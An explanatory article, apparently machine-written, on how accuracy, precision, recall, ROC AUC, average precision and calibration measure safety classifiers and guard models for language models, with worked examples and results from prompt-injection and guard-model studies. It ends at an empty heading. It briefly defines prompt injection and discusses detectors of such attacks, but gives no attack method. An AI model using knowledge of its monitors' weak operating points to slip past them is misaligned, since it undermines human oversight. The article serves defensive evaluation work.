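# Threshold-free and threshold-dependent metrics for binary safety classifiers

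## What do accuracy, precision, recall, ROC AUC and average precision measure?

A safety classifier is a model that gives content or behaviour a numerical score for harmfulness. Companies use these classifiers with large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and AI agents. Some classifiers score users' requests, others score the model's answers, and others score an agent's actions. A higher score means that the classifier rates the item as more likely to be harmful. The system flags every item that scores at or above a set threshold and allows the rest.

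Threshold-dependent metrics for a safety classifier, such as accuracy, precision and recall, measure its decisions at one threshold. Threshold-free metrics, chiefly ROC AUC and average precision (AP), measure how well its scores rank harmful items above benign ones across all thresholds. Evaluations often report both. For example, *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast prompt filter, reports that its best classifier has a precision of 95.2%, a recall of 95.9% and an F1 score of 0.955 at a threshold of 0.25, and a ROC AUC of 0.990. Setting the threshold at 0.5 would almost certainly have changed the precision, recall and F1 score, but not the ROC AUC.

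### From score to decision

The simplest arrangement is a prompt filter with a single threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests one in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The filter, Jev, estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the system blocks the prompt if the estimate is 0.5 or more. The paper also tests a version with two prompt thresholds. This version sends prompts scored below 0.3 straight to the model and blocks those scored 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes a response, Jev scores that response, and the user sees it only if the score is below 0.5.

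Output filters score what the model writes, and some do so while it is still writing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that produces a new probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). The filter stops the response when one token reaches 0.975 or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. A single threshold on every token would react to isolated spikes, while a rule that required a long run of high scores could never catch a harmful answer of two or three words. In benchmarks, a response counts as unsafe if the rule fires anywhere in it, so the outcome is still one flag or one "allow" per item.

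A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than the text. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe takes very little extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the prompt and adds a constant. A sigmoid function converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. They also built a cascade with two thresholds, much like the one for Jev. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and passes the uncertain prompts to an LLM. Passing on about 8% of the prompts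 brought the error rate below that of the probe or the LLM alone, though with wide error bars.

The LLM in that cascade reads an instruction and the prompt, then returns a decision without a score. Many off-the-shelf classifiers do the same. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists several guard models that return a text label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and one, Octopus, that also supplies quantitative safety scores. An evaluator who has only labels can still compute accuracy, precision and recall, but a ranking metric requires a finer-grained score. The evaluator can often use the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe", if the developer exposes it.

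Every metric also compares the classifier's output with a label, harmful or benign, for each test item. The result depends heavily on whether that label describes the prompt or the response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models and labelled the prompt and the response separately. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi is a harmful prompt, but if the model refuses, the response is safe. The two sets of labels agreed on only 50.46% of the pairs, so a good prompt filter would look poor against the response labels, whatever its scores or threshold. The metrics are also calculated as if the labels were correct, although two human annotators agreed on 92.57% of a sample of 1,050 pairs, which leaves some labels open to doubt.

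### What the decisions at one threshold show

Once there is a threshold, each test item falls into one of four groups. Harmful items that the classifier flags are true positives (TP), and harmful items that it allows are false negatives (FN). Benign items that it flags are false positives (FP), and benign items that it allows are true negatives (TN). The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix, and as Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, set out, the usual metrics all come from it:

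- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are right
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, also called the true positive rate (TPR)
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the classifier flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

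Precision and FPR are easy to confuse because both depend on false positives, but they have different denominators. FPR is the share of benign items that are flagged, so it measures how often the filter will bother an innocent user. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so it measures how much of a reviewer's queue is worth reading. Unlike FPR, precision therefore depends on how common harmful items are.

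Take a test set of ten items, four harmful (H) and six benign (B). Suppose that a classifier's scores put them in this order, from highest to lowest:

H H B H B B H B B B

If the threshold falls just below the fourth item, the classifier flags three harmful items and one benign one. It misses one harmful item and correctly allows five benign ones. Accuracy is 8/10 = 0.80, precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, F1 is 0.75 and FPR is 1/6 = 0.17.

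Raising the threshold until the classifier flags only the top item lowers accuracy to 0.70 and recall to 0.25, and raises precision to 1.00. F1 is 0.40, well below the 0.625 average of precision and recall, because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. The same happened when Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, on prompts without the responses. Its recall was 0.851 and its precision 0.071, which gave an F1 of 0.132, although it would have looked like a fairly good filter to a reader who saw only the recall.

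F1 also leaves out true negatives. Macro-F1 is meant to address this by averaging two F1 scores, one with the harmful class as positive and one with the benign class as positive. With the top four items flagged, the benign class has a precision of 5/6 (five of the six allowed items are benign) and a recall of 5/6, so its F1 is 0.83 and the macro-F1 is 0.79.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, chose macro-F1 as their main measure of decisions so that the larger class would not dominate. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. One of their test sets has 109 adversarial prompts and 40 benign ones. A useless filter that flagged everything in it would get an accuracy of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.84 on the adversarial class. Its F1 on the benign class would be zero, so its macro-F1, the mean of the two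 F1 scores, would be 0.42.

"Macro" means an unweighted mean, but papers differ in what they average over. Lenin and colleagues report a "six-benchmark macro F1" of 83.6 for HaloGuard 2.0, which appears to be an average over benchmarks, not over the two classes.

### Moving the threshold

Each threshold, together with the recall and FPR it produces, is an operating point. The ten-item ranking has eleven operating points, because the classifier can flag any number of items from zero to ten.

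| Items flagged | TP | FP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
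| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is 0.70 whether the classifier flags one item or seven. With one flagged, it misses three of the four harmful items and flags no benign ones. With seven flagged, it catches all four harmful items but also flags three of the six benign ones. The two scores are the same because accuracy gives missed harmful items and flagged benign items equal weight.

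Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or FPR, but it can raise or lower precision. For example, if the first two flagged items are harmful and the third is benign, precision falls from 1.00 to 0.67. It then rises to 0.75 if the fourth is harmful.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the last two columns of the table, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing. Each harmful item in the ranking moves the curve up by a quarter, and each benign item moves it right by a sixth. If the ranking is perfect, the curve goes straight up to a recall of 1 and then right. The precision-recall curve uses the same operating points but puts recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. It has a saw-tooth shape because precision rises and falls down the table.

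Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for two classifiers on the same test set, one classifier's curve dominates the other's in the ROC plot if and only if it also dominates in the precision-recall plot. When the curves cross, neither classifier dominates.

### ROC AUC

ROC AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under the ROC curve. In the example, the curve moves right six times, once for each benign item. Each step is one sixth wide, and its height is the recall at that point. The recall is 0.50 at the first benign item, 0.75 at the next two and 1.00 at the last three. These six values add up to 5.00, so the ROC AUC is 5.00 / 6, or 0.833.

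ROC AUC is more usefully understood as the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Four harmful and six benign items make 24 pairs. The top two harmful items are above all six benign items, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. The harmful item in fourth place is above five benign items, and the one in seventh place is above three. In total, 20 of the 24 pairs are correct, which again gives 0.833. In the four wrong pairs, the benign item in third place is above two harmful items, and the benign items in fifth and sixth place are each above one.

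The area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs because each step to the right corresponds to one benign item, and the area under that step is proportional to the number of harmful items ranked above it. The threshold doesn't affect this share, so 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order whether the classifier flags one, four or seven items.

### Average precision

AP averages the precision over the ranks at which harmful items appear. In the example they appear at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. The precision at these ranks is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, so

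AP = (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.830.

Software documentation usually defines AP as a sum over thresholds. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, *average_precision_score* computes AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. Recall changes only when the threshold passes a harmful item, so the terms for benign items are zero. In this example, recall changes by a quarter each time, so the sum reduces to the average above. Benign items affect AP only by lowering the precision at harmful items ranked below them, so the three benign items at the very bottom have no effect.

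ROC AUC and AP happen to be nearly equal in this example, but they weight ranking mistakes differently. If the second and third items swap places, a benign item moves up to second place. One more pair is then in the wrong order, so ROC AUC falls from 20/24 to 19/24, or 0.792, and AP falls to 0.747. If the seventh and eighth items swap instead, ROC AUC also falls to 0.792, but AP falls only to 0.813. A wrongly ordered pair lowers ROC AUC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but it lowers AP more near the top of the ranking, among the items that any sensible threshold would flag.

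### Average precision and the area under the curve

Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC or AUC-PR), and AP is a common estimate of it. Documentation differs on whether the two are the same. The scikit-learn documentation distinguishes AP from the area computed with the trapezoidal rule, which it warns "can be too optimistic". Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the manual page for another Python library, describes AP as equivalent to AUPRC.

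AP treats the precision-recall curve as flat steps between operating points, while the trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. On the ten-item ranking, with the curve starting at a precision of 1, AP gives 0.830 and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.811, a difference small enough that it rarely matters.

The difference between AP and the trapezoidal rule grows when many items share a score. Suppose the classifier returns only labels, "unsafe" for the top four items and "safe" for the other six. Apart from flagging nothing, only two operating points remain. Flagging the top four gives a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.75, and flagging all ten gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. AP is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.66, while the trapezoidal rule gives 0.80.

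Davis and Goadrich point out that it is incorrect to connect points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines. With the same labels, an operator who wanted a recall between 0.75 and 1 could flag all four "unsafe" items and toss a coin for each of the six "safe" ones. On average, the coin tosses add 0.5 harmful and 2.5 benign items, bringing the flagged total to 3.5 of each, so recall is 0.875 and precision is about 0.50. The straight line gives a precision of 0.575 at that recall. The true curve falls below the line because the number of flagged items, which is the denominator of precision, grows as recall increases.

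The ROC curve doesn't have this problem because its denominators, the numbers of harmful and benign items in the test set, are fixed. Choosing between two thresholds by coin toss gives, on average, a recall and an FPR halfway between those of the two thresholds. Straight lines between points on the curve are therefore correct and, as Richardson and colleagues note, the calculation is unambiguous. The label-only classifier has a ROC AUC of 0.792 because 15 pairs are in the right order, eight are ties that count half, and one is in the wrong order.

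AUPRC values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states its calculation method. The choice of method makes little difference for classifiers with fine-grained scores and a large test set, but it can make a large difference for guard models with only a few distinct scores.

### Chance levels

A classifier that scores items at random puts half of the harmful-benign pairs in the right order on average, so its average ROC AUC is 0.5 on any test set. A ROC AUC below 0.5 means the order is worse than random, and reversing the scores would turn 0.3 into 0.7, for example.

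The chance level for AP is the prevalence, the share of harmful items in the test set. If scores are random, the flagged items contain about the same share of harmful ones as the whole set at every threshold, so precision stays close to the prevalence. This approximation is less accurate in small sets. Random orderings of ten items, four of them harmful, have an average AP of about 0.53, not 0.40, because a harmful item that lands in first place by luck contributes a precision of 1. With 400 harmful items among 1,000, the average is 0.404, a negligible difference from the prevalence.

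The minimum AP also varies with the proportion of harmful items. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) points out that a classifier can reach any point of the ROC plot but not every point of the precision-recall plot. With four harmful items in ten, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.40, the lowest possible at full recall. The worst possible ranking, with all six benign items on top, has a ROC AUC of 0 and an AP of 0.28.

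An AP thus means little without the prevalence. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, only 3.56% of the test pairs were harmful. Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.052 when given only the prompts, which is little better than chance, and 0.885 when also given the responses. In Akinrele and Gowda's test set, 73% of the prompts were adversarial. Their simplest detector, which uses only words and word pairs, had an AUC-PR of 0.954, against a chance level of about 0.73. An AP of 0.60 would be respectable on the first test set but worse than chance on the second.

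### Changing the scores without changing the order

ROC AUC and AP depend only on how the scores rank the items. The LMU Munich lecture slides for Introduction to Machine Learning say that ROC AUC "abstracts from the actual classification scores and considers only their rank". The same is true of AP, since the precision at each rank depends only on which items are at or above that rank. Any change to the scores that preserves their order therefore leaves both metrics unchanged. For instance, the ten-item example will still have a ROC AUC of 0.833 and an AP of 0.830 if the scores are halved, squared (if none is negative) or converted from probabilities to log-odds.

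Squaring the scores does change the decisions if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the top four items have scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, the rest score lower, and the threshold is 0.6. The classifier flags four items and has an accuracy of 0.80. After squaring, the fourth score is 0.38, so the classifier flags only three items. Accuracy falls to 0.70, precision from 0.75 to 0.67, and recall from 0.75 to 0.50. An operator who knew about the squaring could restore the old decisions by moving the threshold to 0.36. Because ROC AUC and average precision depend only on the order of the scores, they also provide no information about calibration, which is the agreement between scores read as probabilities and the observed frequency of harm.

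The change must preserve the order strictly, so that items with different scores still have different scores afterwards. Rounding does not meet this condition because it can turn different scores into ties, as happens when a developer stores scores to one decimal place or a guard model gives nearly every item either 0.00 or 1.00. Reducing the ten scores to "unsafe" for the top four and "safe" for the rest created ties that lowered the ROC AUC from 0.833 to 0.792 and the AP from 0.83 to 0.66.

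## Why can a classifier rank examples almost perfectly and still decide badly?

A classifier can score every harmful prompt above every benign one and still miss all the harmful ones. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Every benign prompt scores below 0.25, and every harmful prompt scores between 0.30 and 0.45. The ranking is perfect, so ROC AUC and AP are both 1. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the classifier flags nothing, so recall is 0, precision is undefined and accuracy is 0.50. A threshold of 0.27 would classify all 200 prompts correctly.

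An operator could use the scores in this example to separate the two classes, but the threshold is in the wrong place, and ranking metrics can't show that.

### Prompt-injection detectors with fixed thresholds

Akinrele and Gowda found a milder version of the same problem in real detectors. They pooled prompts from three public datasets (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a prompt-injection set from the company Deepset) and split them into 694 for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1 on the validation prompts, then kept that threshold for every test. They repeated this on three random splits and averaged the results.

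They also tested the detectors on three sets from other sources, each with equal numbers of adversarial and benign prompts. The first combines 384 harmful requests from HarmBench with 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The second, a "hard-negative" set, has 339 injection attacks and 339 benign prompts that contain attack-like wording. The third, the Qualifire benchmark, has 1,993 prompts of each kind.

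The table compares three detectors. The word-frequency model applies logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs, weighted by how distinctive they are. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are pre-trained language models that Akinrele and Gowda trained further on the 694 prompts.

| Test set | Detector | ROC AUC | AP | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Word-frequency | 0.896 | 0.954 | 0.600 | 0.595 |
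| | RoBERTa | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.954 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.935 |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | Word-frequency | 0.673 | 0.718 | 0.578 | 0.496 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.756 | 0.753 |
| Hard negatives | Word-frequency | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.812 | 0.666 | 0.636 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.747 | 0.731 |
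| Qualifire | Word-frequency | 0.743 | 0.697 | 0.675 | 0.673 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.643 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.637 |

On the test set from the training sources, the word-frequency model ranks examples much better than it classifies them. Its ROC AUC is 0.896, far above the chance level of 0.5. Its AP is 0.954, which is less impressive because the chance level is 0.73. But its accuracy is only 0.600, below the 0.73 it would get by flagging everything.

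The accuracy and macro-F1 together indicate that the threshold was too high. With 109 adversarial and 40 benign prompts, they are consistent with a detector that correctly allows nearly all the benign prompts but misses about half of the adversarial ones. A lower threshold with a 10% false positive rate would have caught 68% of the adversarial prompts, giving an accuracy of about 0.74 and a macro-F1 of about 0.72 from the same detector scores.

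RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by contrast, both rank and decide well on this test set. DeBERTa ranks slightly better and RoBERTa decides slightly better, but their accuracy differs by about two prompts out of 149.

On the other three sets, a better ranking often does not produce better decisions. RoBERTa's ROC AUC on Qualifire is almost 0.10 higher than the word-frequency model's, yet their accuracies are nearly equal and RoBERTa's macro-F1 is lower. The word-frequency model has the best ranking and the best decisions on the hard negatives, where the threshold that gave poor decisions on familiar data happens to work well.

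Another pair of detectors isolates the effect of the decision rule. One applies logistic regression to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt's meaning. The other adds hand-written rules about the structure of attacks. On Qualifire, both have a ROC AUC of 0.803 and an AP of 0.768, but the rules raise accuracy from 0.722 to 0.731 and macro-F1 from 0.715 to 0.730. The rules apparently change some borderline decisions without changing the scores used to compute ROC AUC and AP.

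Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains much of the gap between ranking and decisions, although they acknowledge that they did not measure calibration. It can't explain the whole gap, because they read recall at fixed low false positive rates directly from the ROC curve, and any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves that curve unchanged. Such a recalibration would not have helped the word-frequency model either, because a threshold chosen on the recalibrated validation scores would have produced the same decisions. It remains unclear why the model's original threshold failed on test prompts from the same pool.

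### Calibration

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 prompts that score about 0.8 are harmful. Most studies of guard models instead measure how closely accuracy matches confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its own decision. A prompt with a score of 0.9 gets the decision "harmful" with a confidence of 0.9, and one with a score of 0.2 gets "benign" with a confidence of 0.8.

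The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m and N is the total. In the opening example, suppose all the harmful prompts score 0.40 and all the benign ones score 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the harmful prompts benign with confidence 0.60 and is always wrong, a gap of 0.60. It labels the benign prompts benign with confidence 0.90 and is always right, a gap of 0.10. Each group is half of the set, so the ECE is 0.35 despite the perfect ranking.

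Real classifiers are more often overconfident than underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. They traced part of the problem to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident in those answers. In one experiment, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

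Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They computed each score by rescaling the probabilities of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to 1. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the paper describes an ECE above 10% as poor. Most of the models were overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%. On prompts written to bypass safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so good decisions at one threshold don't guarantee usable probabilities either.

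More recent studies also find good rankings alongside poor calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard has a high AUPRC but a much higher ECE than the paper's own guard model, and makes more errors with over 90% confidence. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct. On datasets outside their training data, these models were good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones, but the best ECE was 0.206.

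A classifier can have a low ECE and still rank examples poorly. If it gave every item a score equal to the prevalence, it would be perfectly calibrated but have a ROC AUC of 0.5.

### What a temperature can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling is the simplest common remedy for overconfidence. It converts each score p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a positive number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 4, for example, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.53. Developers usually choose the T that minimises log loss on labelled data held out from training. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

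Because T is positive, dividing by it never changes the sign of z. Each score therefore stays on the same side of 0.5, and no decision at that threshold changes. The order of the scores doesn't change either, so ROC AUC and AP stay the same. At any other threshold, decisions can change unless the operator adjusts the threshold to match.

In the opening example, temperature scaling cannot raise the harmful prompts' scores above 0.5, so recall stays at 0. It can still make the ECE very low. At T = 100, all the confidences fall between 0.50 and 0.51 and half of the decisions are right, so the ECE drops from 0.35 to about 0.003. Minimising the log loss would give a temperature close to 1 instead, but it would not improve recall either.

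*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows the same limit on real models. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items from seven public datasets, roughly half harmful and half benign. Hu tested six general-purpose LLMs on it as moderators. The models chose between A, "flag", and B, "do not flag", and Hu used the probabilities of the two letters as scores.

Two of the models failed in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 0.54 and 0.68, show that both performed badly, but not that one would overwhelm users with false alarms and the other would let through most of the harm. ECE alone would also be a poor guide, since OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE of the six models, 0.127, and by far the highest miss rate.

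All six models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118. The scaling changed no decisions, so Llama still flagged 85% of the benign items.

How well temperature scaling works also depends on the data used to fit the temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and applied them to other benchmarks. For Llama Guard on the WildGuardMix prompts, this reduced the ECE only from 28.6% to 26.0%. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data instead reduced it to 19.9%.

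### Moving the threshold or adding an offset

Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, replaces z with az + b, where a and b are parameters, before converting back to a probability. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. The offset b shifts all the scores by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it can move probabilities across 0.5.

In the opening example, a = 1 and b = 1 are enough. The harmful scores of 0.30 to 0.45 become 0.54 to 0.69, while the benign scores, all below 0.25, stay below 0.48. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 0 to 1, and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 1. Lowering the threshold on the original scores to 0.27 gives the same recall and accuracy.

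Some calibration methods add an offset, though they aren't described that way. Liu and colleagues tested contextual calibration, which corrects for a guard model's bias by dividing its probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by the probabilities it gives them for an empty input, such as a single space. For a two-way decision at 0.5, this is equivalent to moving the threshold to the model's "unsafe" probability for the empty input.

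Llama Guard gave a space a 75.5% probability of being safe, so its threshold effectively moves from 0.5 to 0.245. WildGuard gave it 99.5%, so its threshold moves to 0.005, low enough to flag almost anything. Consistent with this, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are safe.

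Offsets can also arise by accident. Hu swapped the letters so that A meant "do not flag" and B meant "flag". Before the swap, OLMo flagged 3% of the benign items on a benchmark of moral judgements and missed 80% of the harmful ones. After the swap, it flagged 73% and missed 2%. Much of its apparent leniency therefore seems to have come from a bias towards one letter. A new threshold might have corrected some of this, but Hu does not report ROC AUC, so it is hard to know how well OLMo ranked the items.

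### When the decisions look better than the ranking

A classifier can also decide well despite ranking some examples badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are harmful, and the classifier scores 45 of the harmful items above every benign item and the other five below every benign item. Those five might be attacks written in a code that the classifier cannot decode.

The ROC AUC is 0.90 because 90% of the harmful-benign pairs are in the right order. A threshold just below the 45 high-scoring items flags exactly those items, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.995. A filter that flagged nothing would still have an accuracy of 0.95 on this set, but precision and recall show that the decisions are good.

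The ROC AUC is comparatively low because all five missed items rank below all 950 benign ones. If they ranked in the middle of the benign items instead, the ROC AUC would be 0.95. The decisions at this threshold would be the same, because the classifier misses these items whether they rank just below the threshold or at the very bottom.

A second classifier might have a ROC AUC of 0.98 and make worse decisions than the first by most measures. Suppose it scores 19 benign items highest, followed by all 50 harmful ones and then the remaining 931 benign items. The most accurate threshold flags the top 69 items, which gives a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.981. An operator who needed to catch every harmful item would still choose this classifier, but one who wanted few false alarms would choose the first, despite its lower ROC AUC.

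### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Threshold-dependent metrics can also look better than they should if the evaluator chooses the threshold on the same examples used to compute them. Some of the apparent gain is then luck and will not carry over to new data.

Choosing the best threshold on the same items used to measure accuracy inflates the result. Suppose a classifier gives random scores to 50 harmful and 50 benign items. Its accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance is 0.50 on average. If the evaluator tries every threshold and keeps the best, the average accuracy rises to 0.558. With 500 items of each kind, it is 0.519. The average ROC AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

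Medical researchers have measured the same effect on a real test. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) drew samples of various sizes from a large database, picked the best cutoff in each, and compared the results with those for the best cutoff in the full database. In samples of 100 people, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) at the chosen cutoff was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than the full-database value. The excess was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity, which is 1 − FPR, stayed within about one point of the full-database value at every sample size.

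These errors may differ in size for safety classifiers, which have different scores and different shares of positive cases. The same mechanism applies, though, and many safety test sets have only a few hundred items. Akinrele and Gowda avoided the problem by fixing their thresholds on validation data. The 0.74 accuracy estimated above for their word-frequency model is still subject to it, because the estimate uses an operating point read from the test results. It shows that the ranking allowed better decisions, but not that anyone could have found the right threshold in advance.

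### ROC AUC for yes-or-no classifiers

A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single operating point besides flagging nothing and flagging everything. Its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, from the bottom left corner to that point and from there to the top right corner. The area underneath is

ROC AUC = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2.

When AUROC is computed from a classifier's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, it equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of harmful and benign items that the classifier gets right. AUROC is normally threshold-free, but here it measures performance only at the threshold the developer has already chosen.

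It is unfair to compare a ROC AUC computed from yes-or-no decisions with one computed from graded scores. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmful and benign examples follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for a ROC AUC of 0.90. If the developer released only yes-or-no decisions from the same classifier, the ROC AUC would be at most 0.82, even at the best threshold. At a strict threshold with an FPR of 1%, recall would be 0.30 and the ROC AUC would be 0.65.

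Comparing the ROC AUC of a yes-or-no model with that of a graded one can favour the wrong model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an FPR of 4.4% and a recall of 65.1% on the WildGuardMix prompts, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.80 when calculated from those decisions alone. A rival with bell-shaped graded scores and a ROC AUC of 0.85 would look better, but at the same FPR it would catch only about 41% of the harmful prompts. It is fairer to compare the two models' recall at the yes-or-no model's FPR.

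Evaluators can often avoid the problem by using the probability behind the label. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Taiwanese usage, calculates AUPRC this way. The method works only if the probabilities vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that answers directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. The direct model's scores are usable, with an ECE of 4.3% that falls to 1.5% after scaling with a single temperature. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of the scores are at zero or one, so its ROC curve is close to that of a yes-or-no classifier, and moving the threshold between those values changes almost no decisions.

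## Why can a high ROC AUC go with poor detection at a low false positive rate?

ROC AUC equals the average recall over all false positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 100%. Operators have no use for most of that range, because nobody would run a filter that blocked half of all innocent requests. Harmful items are usually rare in real traffic, so even an FPR of 1% can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The range from 0 to 1% FPR makes up only 0.01 of the ROC plot's total area, so a classifier can detect no harmful items there and still have a ROC AUC of 0.99.

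Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign prompts and 100 harmful ones. Ten benign prompts get the highest scores, followed by all 100 harmful prompts and then the other 990 benign ones. The ROC AUC is 0.99 because the harmful prompt scores higher in 99% of the harmful-benign pairs. An operator who can accept at most nine false alarms, an FPR of 0.9%, catches none of the harmful prompts, although accepting a tenth would raise recall from 0 to 1.

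The same geometry limits what a ROC AUC can guarantee. If r is the recall at 1% FPR, recall is at most r inside the strip and at most 1 outside it. The area is therefore at most 0.01r + 0.99, which rearranges to

r ≥ (ROC AUC − 0.99) / 0.01.

A ROC AUC of 0.998 guarantees a recall of at least 80% at 1% FPR, and 0.995 guarantees at least 50%. A ROC AUC of 0.99 or below guarantees no minimum recall. ROC AUC also sets an upper limit. Recall never falls as FPR rises, so it stays at or above its 1% FPR value over the remaining 99% of the FPR range. Recall at 1% FPR is therefore at most ROC AUC / 0.99. A classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.987 could have any recall from 0 to 99.7% at 1% FPR.

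### Llama Prompt Guard

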